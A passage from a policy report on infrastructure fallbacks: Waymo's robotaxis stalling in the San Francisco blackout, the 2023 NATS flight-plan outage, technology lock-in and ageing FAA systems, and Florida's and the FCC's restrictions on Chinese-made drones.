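Smith gives reasons why the real queue could have been worse. He has seen poor systems across the industry for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when they exceed capacity, and these can add delays. Some of Waymo's cars were also blocking others, and an answer to the second car in a line is wasted if the first has not moved. If one answer in five is wasted this way, 70 assistants do the work of 56. He suggests that companies would need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their software treats each car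 as a separate case.

The example's figures are invented, apart from the 70 assistants and the numbers of cars, because neither Waymo nor its rivals publish how often their cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for this information for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to provide it. Waymo told Markey that it sets staffing using records of requests by city and time of day, together with forecasts of trips and mileage. This method should work well for a Friday night, but it may not work for a blackout, because the records include few blackouts.

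State Grid's robots could produce the same kind of queue, as in the earlier example of 2,000 robots stranded in a storm. The number of helpers in that example was a guess. Waymo's experience is evidence that a well-funded company with a mature system can misjudge how many helpers it needs.

### Fifty-five minutes

The condition *D* + *A* < *T* from the Ohio blackout also applies here. Requests surged at about 17:00 and Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55, so noticing the problem and deciding to act took about 55 minutes in total. By then a Waymo car had blocked a fire engine. Suspending the service did not empty the streets, because the remaining cars still had to park or return to their depots through the dark junctions.

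Waymo's representatives gave the supervisors two reasons for the delay. Company protocol was to take passengers to their destinations, so Waymo did not want to cancel trips under way. Power also returned later than PG&E had estimated. Both reasons are understandable, but signals had been failing since noon and Waymo's own buildings had been losing power since about 15:00. The company could have reduced the number of cars in the area before the assistants fell behind.

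A queue clears much faster if the company acts early. In the example, suppose Waymo takes enough cars off the road to bring requests down from 100 to 60 a minute. The assistants can then clear ten waiting cars a minute. If Waymo does this after five minutes, when 150 cars are waiting, the queue clears in 15 minutes, but if it does so after 20 minutes, when 600 are waiting, clearing them takes an hour.

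Reducing the number of taxis before the remote assistants are overwhelmed is the same kind of remedy that might have prevented the 2003 blackout in Ohio, where FirstEnergy needed to cut demand before its lines overloaded. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available taxis if necessary. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should shorten *D*. The alert won't change *A* unless somebody has authority to suspend a profitable service on a Saturday evening before anything has visibly gone wrong.

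### Fewer requests or more people

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out and notify the cars there. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the supervisors that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This makes sense because cutting requests from 100 a minute to 60 shortens the queue more than adding 30 assistants, whom the company would have to find and certify in advance.

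It also removes a human check during an emergency, when Sharma and Pursiainen would want people more involved. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that removing the check is the right direction, and that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to proceed without it. Liang, at China Southern Power Grid, similarly argues for robots that seldom need rescuing.

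Whether the human check was worth the delay depends on how often an assistant told a car not to go. If assistants approved 999 of every 1,000 requests, the check mostly caused delay, but if they stopped one car in 20 from driving into danger, dropping it would be reckless. Waymo logs every exchange, so it must have this figure, which would be more useful to regulators than the number of stops. Assistants also make mistakes. Markey's report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after acting on wrong information from an assistant.

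Waymo was less specific about staffing. Jain said that the company could increase the supply of assistants as demand rose, and Cooper said that staffing for large incidents had improved but could not give a number. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines, where about half of them work. Distance probably had little to do with the failure. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from within the United States, and both are tiny compared with the minutes a car had already been waiting. Assistants on another continent also have an advantage in a disaster, since their offices will not lose power at the same time.

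The software update addresses dark traffic signals, the problem that occurred in the power cut. An earthquake could also crack roads, bring down wires and send crowds into the street, and a label for blackouts would not help the cars handle those hazards. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, called the power cut "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake". He wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A drill could test the weak point directly by sending the remote assistants twice their normal load of simulated requests and timing their responses.

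### California's new rules

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The emergency response rules took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. State lawmakers had called for some of these measures in 2024, more than a year before the power cut.

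| Problem in December | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes | Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds |
| Cars inside emergency zones | Local officials can issue electronic orders to keep out, and cars already inside must leave within two minutes |
| First responders moving cars themselves | Vehicles need a manual override, and companies must support training and explain how to remove a vehicle from the road |

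CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* covers the two-minute limit and the override, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) covers the training requirement. Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

Meeting the 30-second rule should take few staff. If each of the evening's 31 calls took 20 minutes and the calls were spread over six hours, fewer than two people would be busy on average, so a small team with no other duties could have answered nearly all of them in time. Waymo's hotline seems to have failed because the surge that overwhelmed the assistants also delayed the people answering the phones.

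The keep-out orders are more ambitious. In March, Cooper could not commit Waymo to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices, and the new rules no longer leave that decision to the company. During the power cut, a firefighter had to leave a scene to deal with a Waymo car that had entered such an area. An early order would have kept that car away. It would do less for a car already stuck in traffic, which could not leave within the required two minutes.

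Both rules deal with calls and orders from outside the company. They don't shorten the queue of requests from the cars themselves, where the trouble started. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, has asked state regulators to consider setting disaster-preparedness expectations for fleets of vehicles without human controls such as a steering wheel or pedals, because police and firefighters cannot move these vehicles without a tow truck. The expectations would reflect fleet size and the operator's resources for dealing with a fleet-wide failure. Extending them to all driverless fleets would better address the cause of December's trouble, since 70 assistants who are enough for 3,000 cars may be far too few for 10,000.

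Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and San Francisco has little power over the cars because state agencies license them. In the summer of 2026, Lurie asked the state to tighten its new rules after two more incidents that, in his view, exposed gaps in how robotaxis operate during emergencies and large public events, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

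### Safer cars and a stuck fleet

Waymo's safety record on ordinary days is good. The company reports that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 88% fewer in San Francisco alone. These are the company's own figures, but the difference is large enough that a fair amount of error would not erase it. If the figures are roughly right, banning the cars because of their failures on one evening would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

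However, crash statistics do not include delays to ambulances. They also average over millions of separate trips, while the trouble in December came from many cars failing at once. Avoiding crashes and keeping junctions clear hardly conflict, since a car can drive as carefully as before and still be programmed to leave a junction when its request for help goes unanswered.

Waymo depended on its assistants, whose capacity (*n* × *r*) fell below what the fleet needed, but San Francisco did not depend on Waymo in the sense used so far. The city lost its driverless taxis for a night, and nobody has claimed that an essential service failed for lack of them. The harm came from cars being in the way. A machine can therefore disrupt a critical service that has never relied on it, and a regulator who checks only for dependence would overlook this risk.

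The city could become dependent later. A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended in 2024 that planners study how a loss of skills or labour might affect evacuations. If driverless taxis put most human drivers out of business and the fleet then stopped in an emergency, the city would have few drivers to move people who don't own cars. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told Axios that California should limit driverless cars to 5% of the state's ride-hailing vehicles. He stands to gain from the limit, and it would give up most of the safety benefit of driverless cars. A city could instead keep a register of people who have agreed to drive buses and vans in an emergency, and call them out once a year to see how many come.

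## Air traffic control: working by hand and replacing old systems

Waymo could take its driverless taxis off the road when they overwhelmed their assistants in San Francisco. Air traffic controllers can only hold back aircraft that are still on the ground, because those in flight need guidance until they land. British controllers had to hold back flights on 28 August 2023, when the software that supplies their flight plans stopped and staff had to enter the plans by hand. The software fed an older system that Britain had hoped to replace in the 2000s. The United States has a similar problem with many more old systems.

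### How one flight plan stopped two processors

An airline files a flight plan to cross controlled airspace, describing the route partly as a list of named points called waypoints. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints and sends the result to each country on the route. In Britain it goes to NATS, the company that controls aircraft between airports. A NATS program called FPRSA-R picks out the British part of the route and passes it to the system that displays flight data to controllers.

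At 08:32 that morning, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, describes how the program processed it. The program found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added, because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

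The program had now calculated that the flight left British airspace long before entering it. It stopped, as its designers intended, to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan, produced the same error and stopped too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed but ran the same software, so it could protect NATS against a hardware failure but not against a fault in that software. NATS uses different software for the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but considered this too expensive for flight plans. A fleet of inspection robots that all run the same model would have the same weakness. A spare could replace a robot with a broken leg, but if the first robot misreads a type of gauge, the spare will probably misread it too.

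The program at least failed obviously, as Bainbridge said automatic systems should, and the engineers got an alert at once. A learning system might have produced a plausible but wrong route and kept running, and nobody would have known to look for an error.

NATS and the program's supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, argued that nobody could reasonably have found the fault in advance. The program had handled more than 15 million plans without triggering it. If the chance is one in 15 million per plan, a test with a million realistic plans would have found the fault only about 6% of the time. However, NATS's design document had covered duplicate waypoint names, and the supplier left that part out of the code. A test of duplicate names would have been far more likely to find the fault. The panel had expected the two companies to check that the code did what the document required.

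According to an addendum to the review, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the program in June 2024 and found that it would have coped. That version contained a separate check, unknown to NATS, that would have flagged the route as nonsense, sent this one plan to staff and continued with the rest. The check disappeared when the supplier substantially rewrote the program in 2021 to support a change to routes in the upper airspace.

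### Sixty plans an hour

Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, which is the operational capacity *n* × *r*. The software typically handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour, so at 800 the manual fallback could carry about 7.5% of the load.

Calling in more people that morning would have helped very little, because the number of terminals also limited manual entry. The control centre at Swanwick, in southern England, had seven, because staff normally use them only to correct the few plans that the software rejects. Sixty plans an hour on seven terminals is about seven minutes per plan, so NATS would have needed about 93 terminals to keep up with 800 plans an hour. The other main centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, had terminals too, but its staff had never trained to enter a full plan.

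For the first hours, stored flight plans hid most of the shortfall. NATS always holds the next four hours of plans, but they go out of date as aircraft leave late or change route. Staff worked mainly on correcting the plans of aircraft already in the air, where an error would be most dangerous. According to NATS's investigation, its teams disagreed about how much time the stored plans gave them, and some thought they could wait until near the end of the four hours before restricting flights. NATS told the panel that the real limit for waiting is about two hours.

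People must notice a failure and act on it before the damage is beyond their control (*D* + *A* < *T*). The fallback could not protect the service because this condition did not hold. Detection (*D*) took a few seconds, but getting the software running again (*A*) took almost six hours, longer than the roughly two hours available (*T*).

NATS therefore cut traffic to match what its staff could handle. From 11:00 it allowed 360 flights an hour through British airspace, which was about 75% of expected demand. It lowered the limit to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00, or about 6% of demand, if demand stayed the same. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03.

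About three-quarters of the day's planned flights still operated, far more than a fallback capacity of 7.5% would suggest. This was because stored data kept flights moving through the morning and the software came back before evening. If the failure had lasted two days, the share of flights operating would have been much closer to 7.5%.

Even so, the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some people did not get home until the following weekend. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for the airlines.

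No safety incidents resulted, which the panel called a significant achievement by the staff. The fallback kept aircraft safely apart but could not keep most of them flying. When the regulator, the CAA, decides whether to audit a new system before approving it, it considers whether controllers could work safely without that system, but it does not ordinarily give much weight to how many flights they could handle. By that standard, seven terminals are an adequate fallback for a service that handles 800 flight plans an hour. The panel recommended that the CAA consider both safety and capacity.

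*M*, the minimum acceptable output, can therefore have two values for the same service. Air traffic control can meet the lower one, safety, by keeping aircraft on the ground. An electricity company can similarly disconnect customers, but losing power may harm a hospital more than a delay harms a holidaymaker.

### Why the repair took six hours

The engineers on duty could restart the program but did not know it in detail. The specialist was on call at home because it was a public holiday. After remote attempts to fix the problem failed, he took an hour and a half to reach Swanwick. His restarts also failed, because the faulty plan was still at the front of a queue in a neighbouring system. Each time the program reconnected, that system sent the plan again and the program stopped.

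Nobody contacted the supplier until more than four hours after the failure. Its engineers estimated that they found the solution within half an hour, because they had designed both systems and understood how the two worked together. NATS staff had followed their rules, which required them to try each level of expertise in turn. The panel noted that no single manager was in charge of the whole incident.

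Many airlines and airports told the panel that NATS had notified them too late. NATS first formally contacted Eurocontrol about restrictions more than two hours after the failure, and some regional airports learned of the problem from BBC News. NATS worried that early warnings might cause more disruption than they prevented. That could be true when engineers fix a fault in 20 minutes, but an airline that hears early can at least keep passengers at home, and an unnecessary warning does little harm. Waymo also lost time in San Francisco by waiting to see whether the trouble would pass.

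### The price of a larger fallback

NATS calculated that about 200 extra staff, working around the clock in shifts for the busiest seven months of the year, could do 80% of the software's work. This would cost £10.75 million a year. If the staff prevented the whole £75 million to £100 million loss, they would pay for themselves as long as such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS's previous major outage was in December 2014, almost nine years earlier.

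The case is therefore closer than NATS's description of the cost as "disproportionate" suggests. But the staff would have prevented only part of the loss, since 80% still leaves a shortfall, and they could not help if a different system failed. NATS also argued that so much typing would introduce errors and make the service less safe. Practice would be a problem too, because these 200 people would do the job for real perhaps one day in a decade. The panel agreed that the expense was not justified.

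The panel preferred cheaper measures. Keeping specialist engineers on site all year would require 102 more people and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million annually, so the panel suggested doing this only in the busy season. It also thought that the program should have set the bad plan aside and continued. NATS replied that the program could not distinguish one faulty plan from many, so stopping was safest. The panel remained unconvinced, and its view is supported by the 2018 version, which would have set this plan aside. Such a safeguard would probably have helped more than 200 typists would, and for much less money.

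### Arthur's model of lock-in

NATS needs FPRSA-R to translate between Eurocontrol's standard format and its main flight data system, NAS, because it adopted NAS long before that format came into effect. Replacing NAS would have been a far larger job, and the translator gave NATS most of the benefit of the new format.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), offers an explanation of how lock-in comes about. In its model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and others B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because more technicians know how to repair it.

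Suppose a user values technology A at 20 points and technology B at 30, and each existing adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value. Four people have already adopted B, so the user's choice depends on how many have adopted A.

| Adopters of A | A's lead over B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 38 | B |
| 7 | 3 | 34 | 38 | B |
| 9 | 5 | 38 | 38 | Tie |
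| 10 | 6 | 40 | 38 | A |

If some users value B 10 points more than A, and each adopter adds 2 points to an option's value, those users will choose A once it leads by more than 10 ÷ 2 = 5 adopters. A is then locked in, because every new user chooses it, whichever option they prefer, and its lead can only grow.

Chance can decide which technology wins, because a few early customers can settle the choice for everyone who comes later. Suppose that both kinds of user are equally common, that their preferences are equally strong and that they follow those preferences in a tie. With each arrival, A's lead is then equally likely to rise or fall by one, until one technology is six ahead, which takes 36 arrivals on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if A gets ahead by three, its chance rises to 75%.

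Arthur concludes from this that the winner may not be the better technology, that nobody can predict the winner from ordinary facts about supply and demand, and that standard taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. Expectations can make lock-in more likely, because a user who expects A to win has a reason to choose it before it is ahead.

### What makes infrastructure costly to leave

Arthur's model has many users, but it is still useful for a single operator like NATS if the operator's own equipment takes the place of the earlier adopters. If a new flight data system were worth 10 points more than the old one, and adapting each connected system subtracted 2 points, replacement would be worthwhile only if fewer than five systems needed adapting. NATS has about 270 systems, though many have no link to NAS.

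These connections are probably the largest switching cost, and NATS does not know exactly what they are. Its investigation found that frequent changes make it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of how everything fits together. NATS classed this finding as minor, but the panel objected that it was major. Without such a map, an operator can't make a good estimate of what leaving would cost.

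Railways have a similar problem with track gauge, the distance between the rails. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, points out that a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it. A company that changed gauge on its own could no longer run through trains onto connecting lines, whether or not the new gauge was better.

Certification also slows replacement. NATS has to show that a new system is safe before controllers rely on it, and the regulator may audit the change. NATS agreed in December 2016 that it needed a new translator, but replacing just that component took until September 2018, and the testing ran longer than planned. A new core system needs the same assurance for many more functions.

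Staff also need retraining. NATS's specialist engineers are each competent on about five systems and learn them on the job, so at first the only experts on a new system are the people who built it. Controllers have to learn new displays while still working shifts on the old ones.

Finally, air traffic control can't close for a month to change its equipment, as a factory can, because aircraft cross Britain every day of the year. The operator has to run the old and new systems side by side for some years, paying for both, keeping them consistent and staying ready to go back to the old one if the new one fails.

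A utility can retire inspection robots one at a time, which lowers their switching costs, but it could not retire a central model such as State Grid's Guangming that way.

### Was keeping the old system a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a technology's long survival does not prove that it was a bad choice. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three situations that other writers tend to mix up:

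- An early choice has lasting effects, but it was as good as any other. Their example is somebody who parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life.
- The choice turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- People knew of a better alternative that they could feasibly have chosen, and still did not choose it.

They call these first-, second- and third-degree path dependence. Only the third is an error that somebody could have corrected. They accept that the first two are common, and argue that writers on lock-in use the plausibility of these harmless cases to support claims about the third.

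It sometimes makes sense to keep an inferior system. Suppose an old system costs 60 a year to run, while a new one would cost 40 a year to run and 30 a year to buy, or 70 in total. The new system is better, but the owner would lose 10 a year by switching. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that this owner is "locked-in" only in a sense that is no cause for concern.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the best-known examples of bad lock-in. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the model, cites the QWERTY keyboard and VHS video recorders as inferior technologies that won. They reject the claim that VHS was notably inferior to its rival, Betamax, and consider the evidence against QWERTY highly problematic. In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013), they recall challenging both the evidence for these theories and their real-world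 use when such claims had entered antitrust cases, most famously the one against Microsoft.

NATS's original choice of NAS looks like the first or second kind. NAS was based on a similar system that the American authorities used, and nothing in the reports suggests that a better one was available.

The decision to keep it for so long is harder to classify. The target for having a replacement running moved from the 2000s to 2015, and is now 2030. NATS has thus believed for two decades that replacement was worthwhile, which sounds like the third kind. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that the delays show how expensive and difficult the change is. In their view, if the cost of a change exceeds its benefit, there was no feasible alternative and therefore no mistake.

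That answer is too convenient, because if every delay counts as evidence of high costs, no operator could ever be shown to have waited too long. A fairer test would compare NATS with air traffic services of similar size that have replaced their core systems, including what they paid and how long replacement took. The panel consulted several foreign providers, but its report contains no such comparison.

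Liebowitz and Margolis also expect people who lose from a bad arrangement to look for a better one. This works best when they can switch suppliers. An airline that dislikes its booking software can buy another, but every airline that crosses Britain must use NATS, and airlines and their passengers bore most of the cost in August 2023. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, are more cautious, saying that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support in private markets but that less is known about other settings. Air traffic control is one of those other settings, so their objection is weaker here, although anyone who says that NATS chose badly still has to prove it.

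The failure is weak evidence against keeping old systems. Its immediate cause was missing logic in a five-year-old program. NATS corrected the code within 21 days, so the error could have been avoided easily without replacing anything else. The panel agreed that the delayed replacement was not directly to blame, though it thought poor understanding of the ageing system had probably contributed.

### The 138 American systems

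After the outage of an ageing system shut down American airspace in 2023, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, assessed whether it could sustain its 138 systems. *Air Traffic Control* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, gives the results. The FAA rated 51 systems (37%) as unsustainable, for reasons such as outdated functions and a lack of spare parts. It rated another 54 (39%) as potentially unsustainable, leaving only 33 with neither rating.

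According to Claims Journal's *GAO Study IDs Critical Risks in Aging U.S. Air Traffic Control Systems* (2024), 58 of the 105 systems with a warning have a critical effect on the safety and efficiency of American airspace, and half of those 58 are in the worse category. The FAA was working to modernise 90 of the 105, but some of those projects would take another 10 to 13 years. Some of the systems with no modernisation plan were at least 30 years old.

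A system can be "unsustainable" without being about to fail. A radar display with no spare parts may work for years, but a single broken component can then put it out of use for good. A record of few failures is therefore weak evidence about the risk.

The FAA is also running out of people who understand the equipment. The Air Current's *GAO report confirms dire state of critical ATC equipment and infrastructure* reports that all 105 systems lacked the manufacturer support, spare parts or in-house knowledge needed to maintain them properly. In Britain, the panel understood that the expertise to maintain NAS and its translator will effectively be gone by 2030, because the people who have it will have retired. The replacement is due that year, so another delay would leave NATS with an old system and nobody to maintain it.

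Old air traffic control systems get more expensive to keep every year, so their users can't stay with them indefinitely, as the term "lock-in" usually suggests they could. The systems also get harder to replace, because the engineers who could tell a supplier what a new one has to do are retiring.

These projects take so long that it is hard to start them on time. In the earlier example, the old system costs 60 a year and the new one costs 70 in total. If the old system's cost rises by 2 a year, it will reach 70 in five years. A replacement that takes ten years to build should therefore have started five years ago, when the old system cost only 50 and keeping it looked clearly cheaper. An operator who waits until the change looks worthwhile will spend ten years paying too much for a system that is becoming less reliable.

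### Newark and the replacement programme

In 2025, two outages affecting Newark, one of New York's main airports, made the weakness of the American system obvious to the public. On 28 April, the controllers in Philadelphia who guide aircraft in and out of Newark lost radar and radio contact for about 90 seconds. A second failure of about the same length followed on 9 May. The FAA had moved this work from Long Island to Philadelphia in 2024, but the radar data still came from New York over telecommunications lines.

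Manual entry of flight plans can't help a controller who loses both radar and radio, and who may have only seconds before two aircraft need an instruction. NATS, by contrast, had about two hours before its stored data became too unreliable. The April failure at Newark lasted a minute and a half, but several controllers took leave afterwards because of the stress, which reduced *n*, the number of people able to do the work, for far longer. Newark was already short of controllers, so flights were delayed and cancelled for weeks, and the FAA limited arrivals and departures.

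In May 2025 the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a plan to replace the national system by the end of 2028. Congress approved $12.5 billion for it that July, and Duffy said the government would need roughly $20 billion more. In December the FAA chose Peraton, a technology contractor that works mainly for the government, to manage the programme.

A target of about three and a half years is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that some projects needed 10 to 13 years. Upfront funding can explain part of the difference, because it lets the FAA buy radios, cables and radars faster. These are also the easiest parts to replace, since a new cable does the same job as the old one and engineers can test it in an afternoon. The software that processes flight data is harder to replace because, like Britain's NAS, it has decades of connections and special cases built into it.

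Replacing old software quickly is also risky, as NATS's 2021 rewrite showed. An old program may contain undocumented checks that the developers of its replacement will unknowingly leave out. The FAA could look for missing checks by running the same flight plans through both programs and investigating every difference in the results. The tests would need to include plans with duplicate names, impossible routes and missing data to show which program handles them correctly, because a rare fault could easily go unnoticed for years in ordinary traffic.

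## Changing supplier: Chinese-made drones and robots in the United States

In 2023, Florida made its public agencies give up drones from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the world market. Several agencies grounded nearly their whole fleets, and the state took about a year and a half to offer a new drone for each old one. This happened even though police drones should be among the easiest machines to buy from another supplier, since they connect to little besides their controllers. Air traffic control systems are harder to replace, partly because so much other equipment connects to them.

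A police force can depend on drones without depending on DJI. It may need drones to find missing people in time, but it depends on DJI only if no other drone can do the job at a price it can afford.

### How much agencies relied on DJI

DroneXL (2025), a drone news site that strongly opposes the bans, puts DJI's share of the American commercial and public-safety market at 70% to 90%. Figures from individual agencies in the Miami Herald's *Florida police aren't happy that DeSantis administration rule grounds popular drones* also suggest a high share. The Orange County sheriff shelved 19 of 25 drones, the Hillsborough sheriff 15 of 16, the Collier sheriff all 31 and Tampa's police all seven. Together they shelved 72 of 79, or 91%. But the St. Petersburg police and the Pasco County sheriff had no Chinese-made drones, so it was possible to manage without them.

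Police used the drones to follow suspects, warn officers of weapons and find missing people, including Alzheimer's patients. Fire departments used them to assess fires and chemical leaks, and Miami-Dade's fire department flew them over the collapsed apartment building in Surfside in 2021. Some cities also used them to inspect infrastructure. Evidence about utilities is more limited. Florida's rule applied to government agencies, so it presumably covered city-owned power and water companies but not private ones.

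### Twenty days to stop flying

A 2021 law required Florida to draw up a list of approved drone makers. On 12 December 2022 the state announced a list without DJI and gave agencies until 1 January to stop using drones from unlisted makers. A broader rule took effect on 5 April 2023 and banned government use of drones from companies based in any "foreign country of concern", including China.

One state senator estimated that agencies had spent $200 million on DJI drones over the years, and DroneXL treats this as the value of the drones Florida discarded. The estimate looks far too high. Broward County paid $300,000 for 63 drones, a little under $5,000 each. At $5,000 each, $200 million would have bought 40,000 drones, more than 600 times Broward's fleet. Even at about $16,000 each, the price of Collier's drones, it would have bought over 12,000. The senator may also have counted software,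 accessories and training.

Florida set aside about $25 million for replacements, enough for 1,000 drones at the maximum grant of $25,000. In the programme's first year, some agencies got only the current value of the old drone, according to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Drone Replacement Program FAQs* (2024). For a worn $2,500 model, that would have covered little of the price of a $15,000 replacement. By July 2024 the state was paying for one new drone per old one, but it didn't replace donated drones because agencies had to show proof of purchase. The money had run out by 15 October 2025, according to the department's *FY25-26 Drone Replacement Program* (2025).

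DroneXL collected these prices:

| Comparison | DJI drone | Approved replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Seminole County Fire Department | About $2,500 | $10,000–$15,000 |
| Agencies in North Carolina | $2,600 | $15,000 |
| DJI Matrice 30T and Skydio X10 | $11,656–$13,481 | $16,000–$20,000 |

The last row compares two professional models, one from DJI and one from the American company Skydio. The Skydio model costs roughly 20% to 70% more, rather than four to six times as much. The larger gaps probably arose because agencies that had managed with a cheap drone could not find a cheap approved one.

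The substitutes also disappointed the people who flew them. At a state senate hearing in March 2023, an Orlando police sergeant reported five failures among approved drones in a year and a half and none among DJI's. An unplugged battery from an approved drone caught fire in a Palm Beach deputy's car. Collier's replacements could not fly at night because their infrared cameras were not safe to use. These witnesses wanted their old drones back, which may have affected their testimony, and the sergeant's count can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of flights. Even so, Collier's replacements were not equal substitutes, because they couldn't be used at night.

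DroneXL reports that the Palm Beach sheriff went from more than 100 drone missions a month to only five in the months after January 2023. After Hurricane Idalia that August, a Florida State University emergency team could send up only one drone and surveyed a fraction of the damaged area. Police could still search on foot or by helicopter, but Palm Beach's helicopters could not launch fast enough for the most urgent cases. Before the ban, Collier's drones reached callers in 92 seconds. A county that now treats two minutes as the acceptable response time has raised its minimum acceptable output, *M*, much as a utility does when it gets used to weekly robot inspections.

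The length of the gap varied widely. Orange County eventually replaced 16 DJI drones with 18 from Skydio, while Broward replaced its 63 with three. Money and advance notice probably explain much of this. For example, a county with 40 drones that last four years buys ten a year anyway. At $18,000 each, switching as the old ones wore out would cost $180,000 a year, but switching all at once would cost $720,000. A bill to give police until 2026 had not received a hearing when the rule took effect.

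### The federal restrictions

The federal government took a more gradual approach. Almost every drone contains a radio, so a new model needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell it. On 22 December 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, a register of equipment that it cannot approve. The restriction applied only to new models, so owners could keep flying their drones and shops could keep selling models already approved. In January 2026, the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those that met the government's "Buy American" standard, both until 1 January 2028.

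Seven months after the first restriction, the FCC proposed to stop the import and sale of some models it had already approved but now called "military-grade". These include drones that have thermal cameras or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or weigh over 55 pounds, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026). Utilities also rely on thermal cameras to inspect substations, so the proposal could affect them as much as the police.

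PetaPixel's *There Are 3,824 Comments on the FCC's Latest Drone Ban* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the comments opposed the proposal as written. The count comes from Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots. People who would lose equipment have more reason to comment than people who would gain a little security, so the tally is better evidence of how strongly users feel than of whether they are right.

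In August the president also announced 100% tariffs on certain drones, which Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones* describes as part of the same effort to move production to the United States. That month the FCC withdrew approval from a drone that its maker had claimed to build in California and Texas. According to Mondaq's *FCC Steps Up Enforcement Of Foreign-Made UAS* (2026), its radio signal appeared identical to a prohibited foreign drone's. An agency that pays to change supplier could therefore receive much the same drone under another name.

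### What ties a buyer to the maker

Even when owners may legally keep a drone or robot, it still needs the maker's software. The FCC's rules restrict changes to equipment on the Covered List, so the December listing would have stopped DJI from sending updates to drones already in use. DroneXL (2026) explains that this applied even to security patches. Without those patches, existing drones would have been more open to attack, although the listing was meant to make drones safer. The FCC waived the restriction in January and later extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029, according to the law firm Steptoe.

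Spare parts are a slower problem. Batteries, motors and flight controllers count as critical components, and TV Technology's *FCC Removes More Drones from Covered List of Banned Products* (2026) warns that owners may have trouble getting parts for repairs. DJI told PetaPixel that the July proposal would make repairs very difficult or impossible. If one drone in five needed a part each year that its owner couldn't get, a fleet of 40 would shrink to about 20 in three years, even if no rule grounded any of them. Taking parts from broken drones would slow the decline but not stop it.

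Online services can also tie a buyer to an American maker. According to DroneXL, Skydio charges $1,499 to $2,999 a year per drone for features that DJI includes in the purchase price. Over five years, the higher rate comes to about $15,000, nearly the price of another drone. An agency that switches from DJI to Skydio may find Skydio just as hard to leave.

Pilots have to learn a new drone's controls and, more importantly, its limits, such as how it behaves in wind or when its battery runs low. Florida's grants covered drones and essential accessories, so agencies apparently had to pay for the retraining. The agencies kept their old batteries and controllers, but these were unlikely to work with another maker's drone.

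Accumulated data probably does little to keep police with a drone supplier, since they rarely need old footage for a new search. It matters more for inspection robots, as in the earlier example of a utility that kept its robots for their archive of thermal images. A robot also has a stored map of the site, a route and a list of gauges to read, all of which staff would have to set up again for a new model. Replacing robots in a substation may therefore be harder than Florida's experience suggests, even though the state's short deadline made changing drones unusually difficult.

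### Security weaknesses in commercial robots

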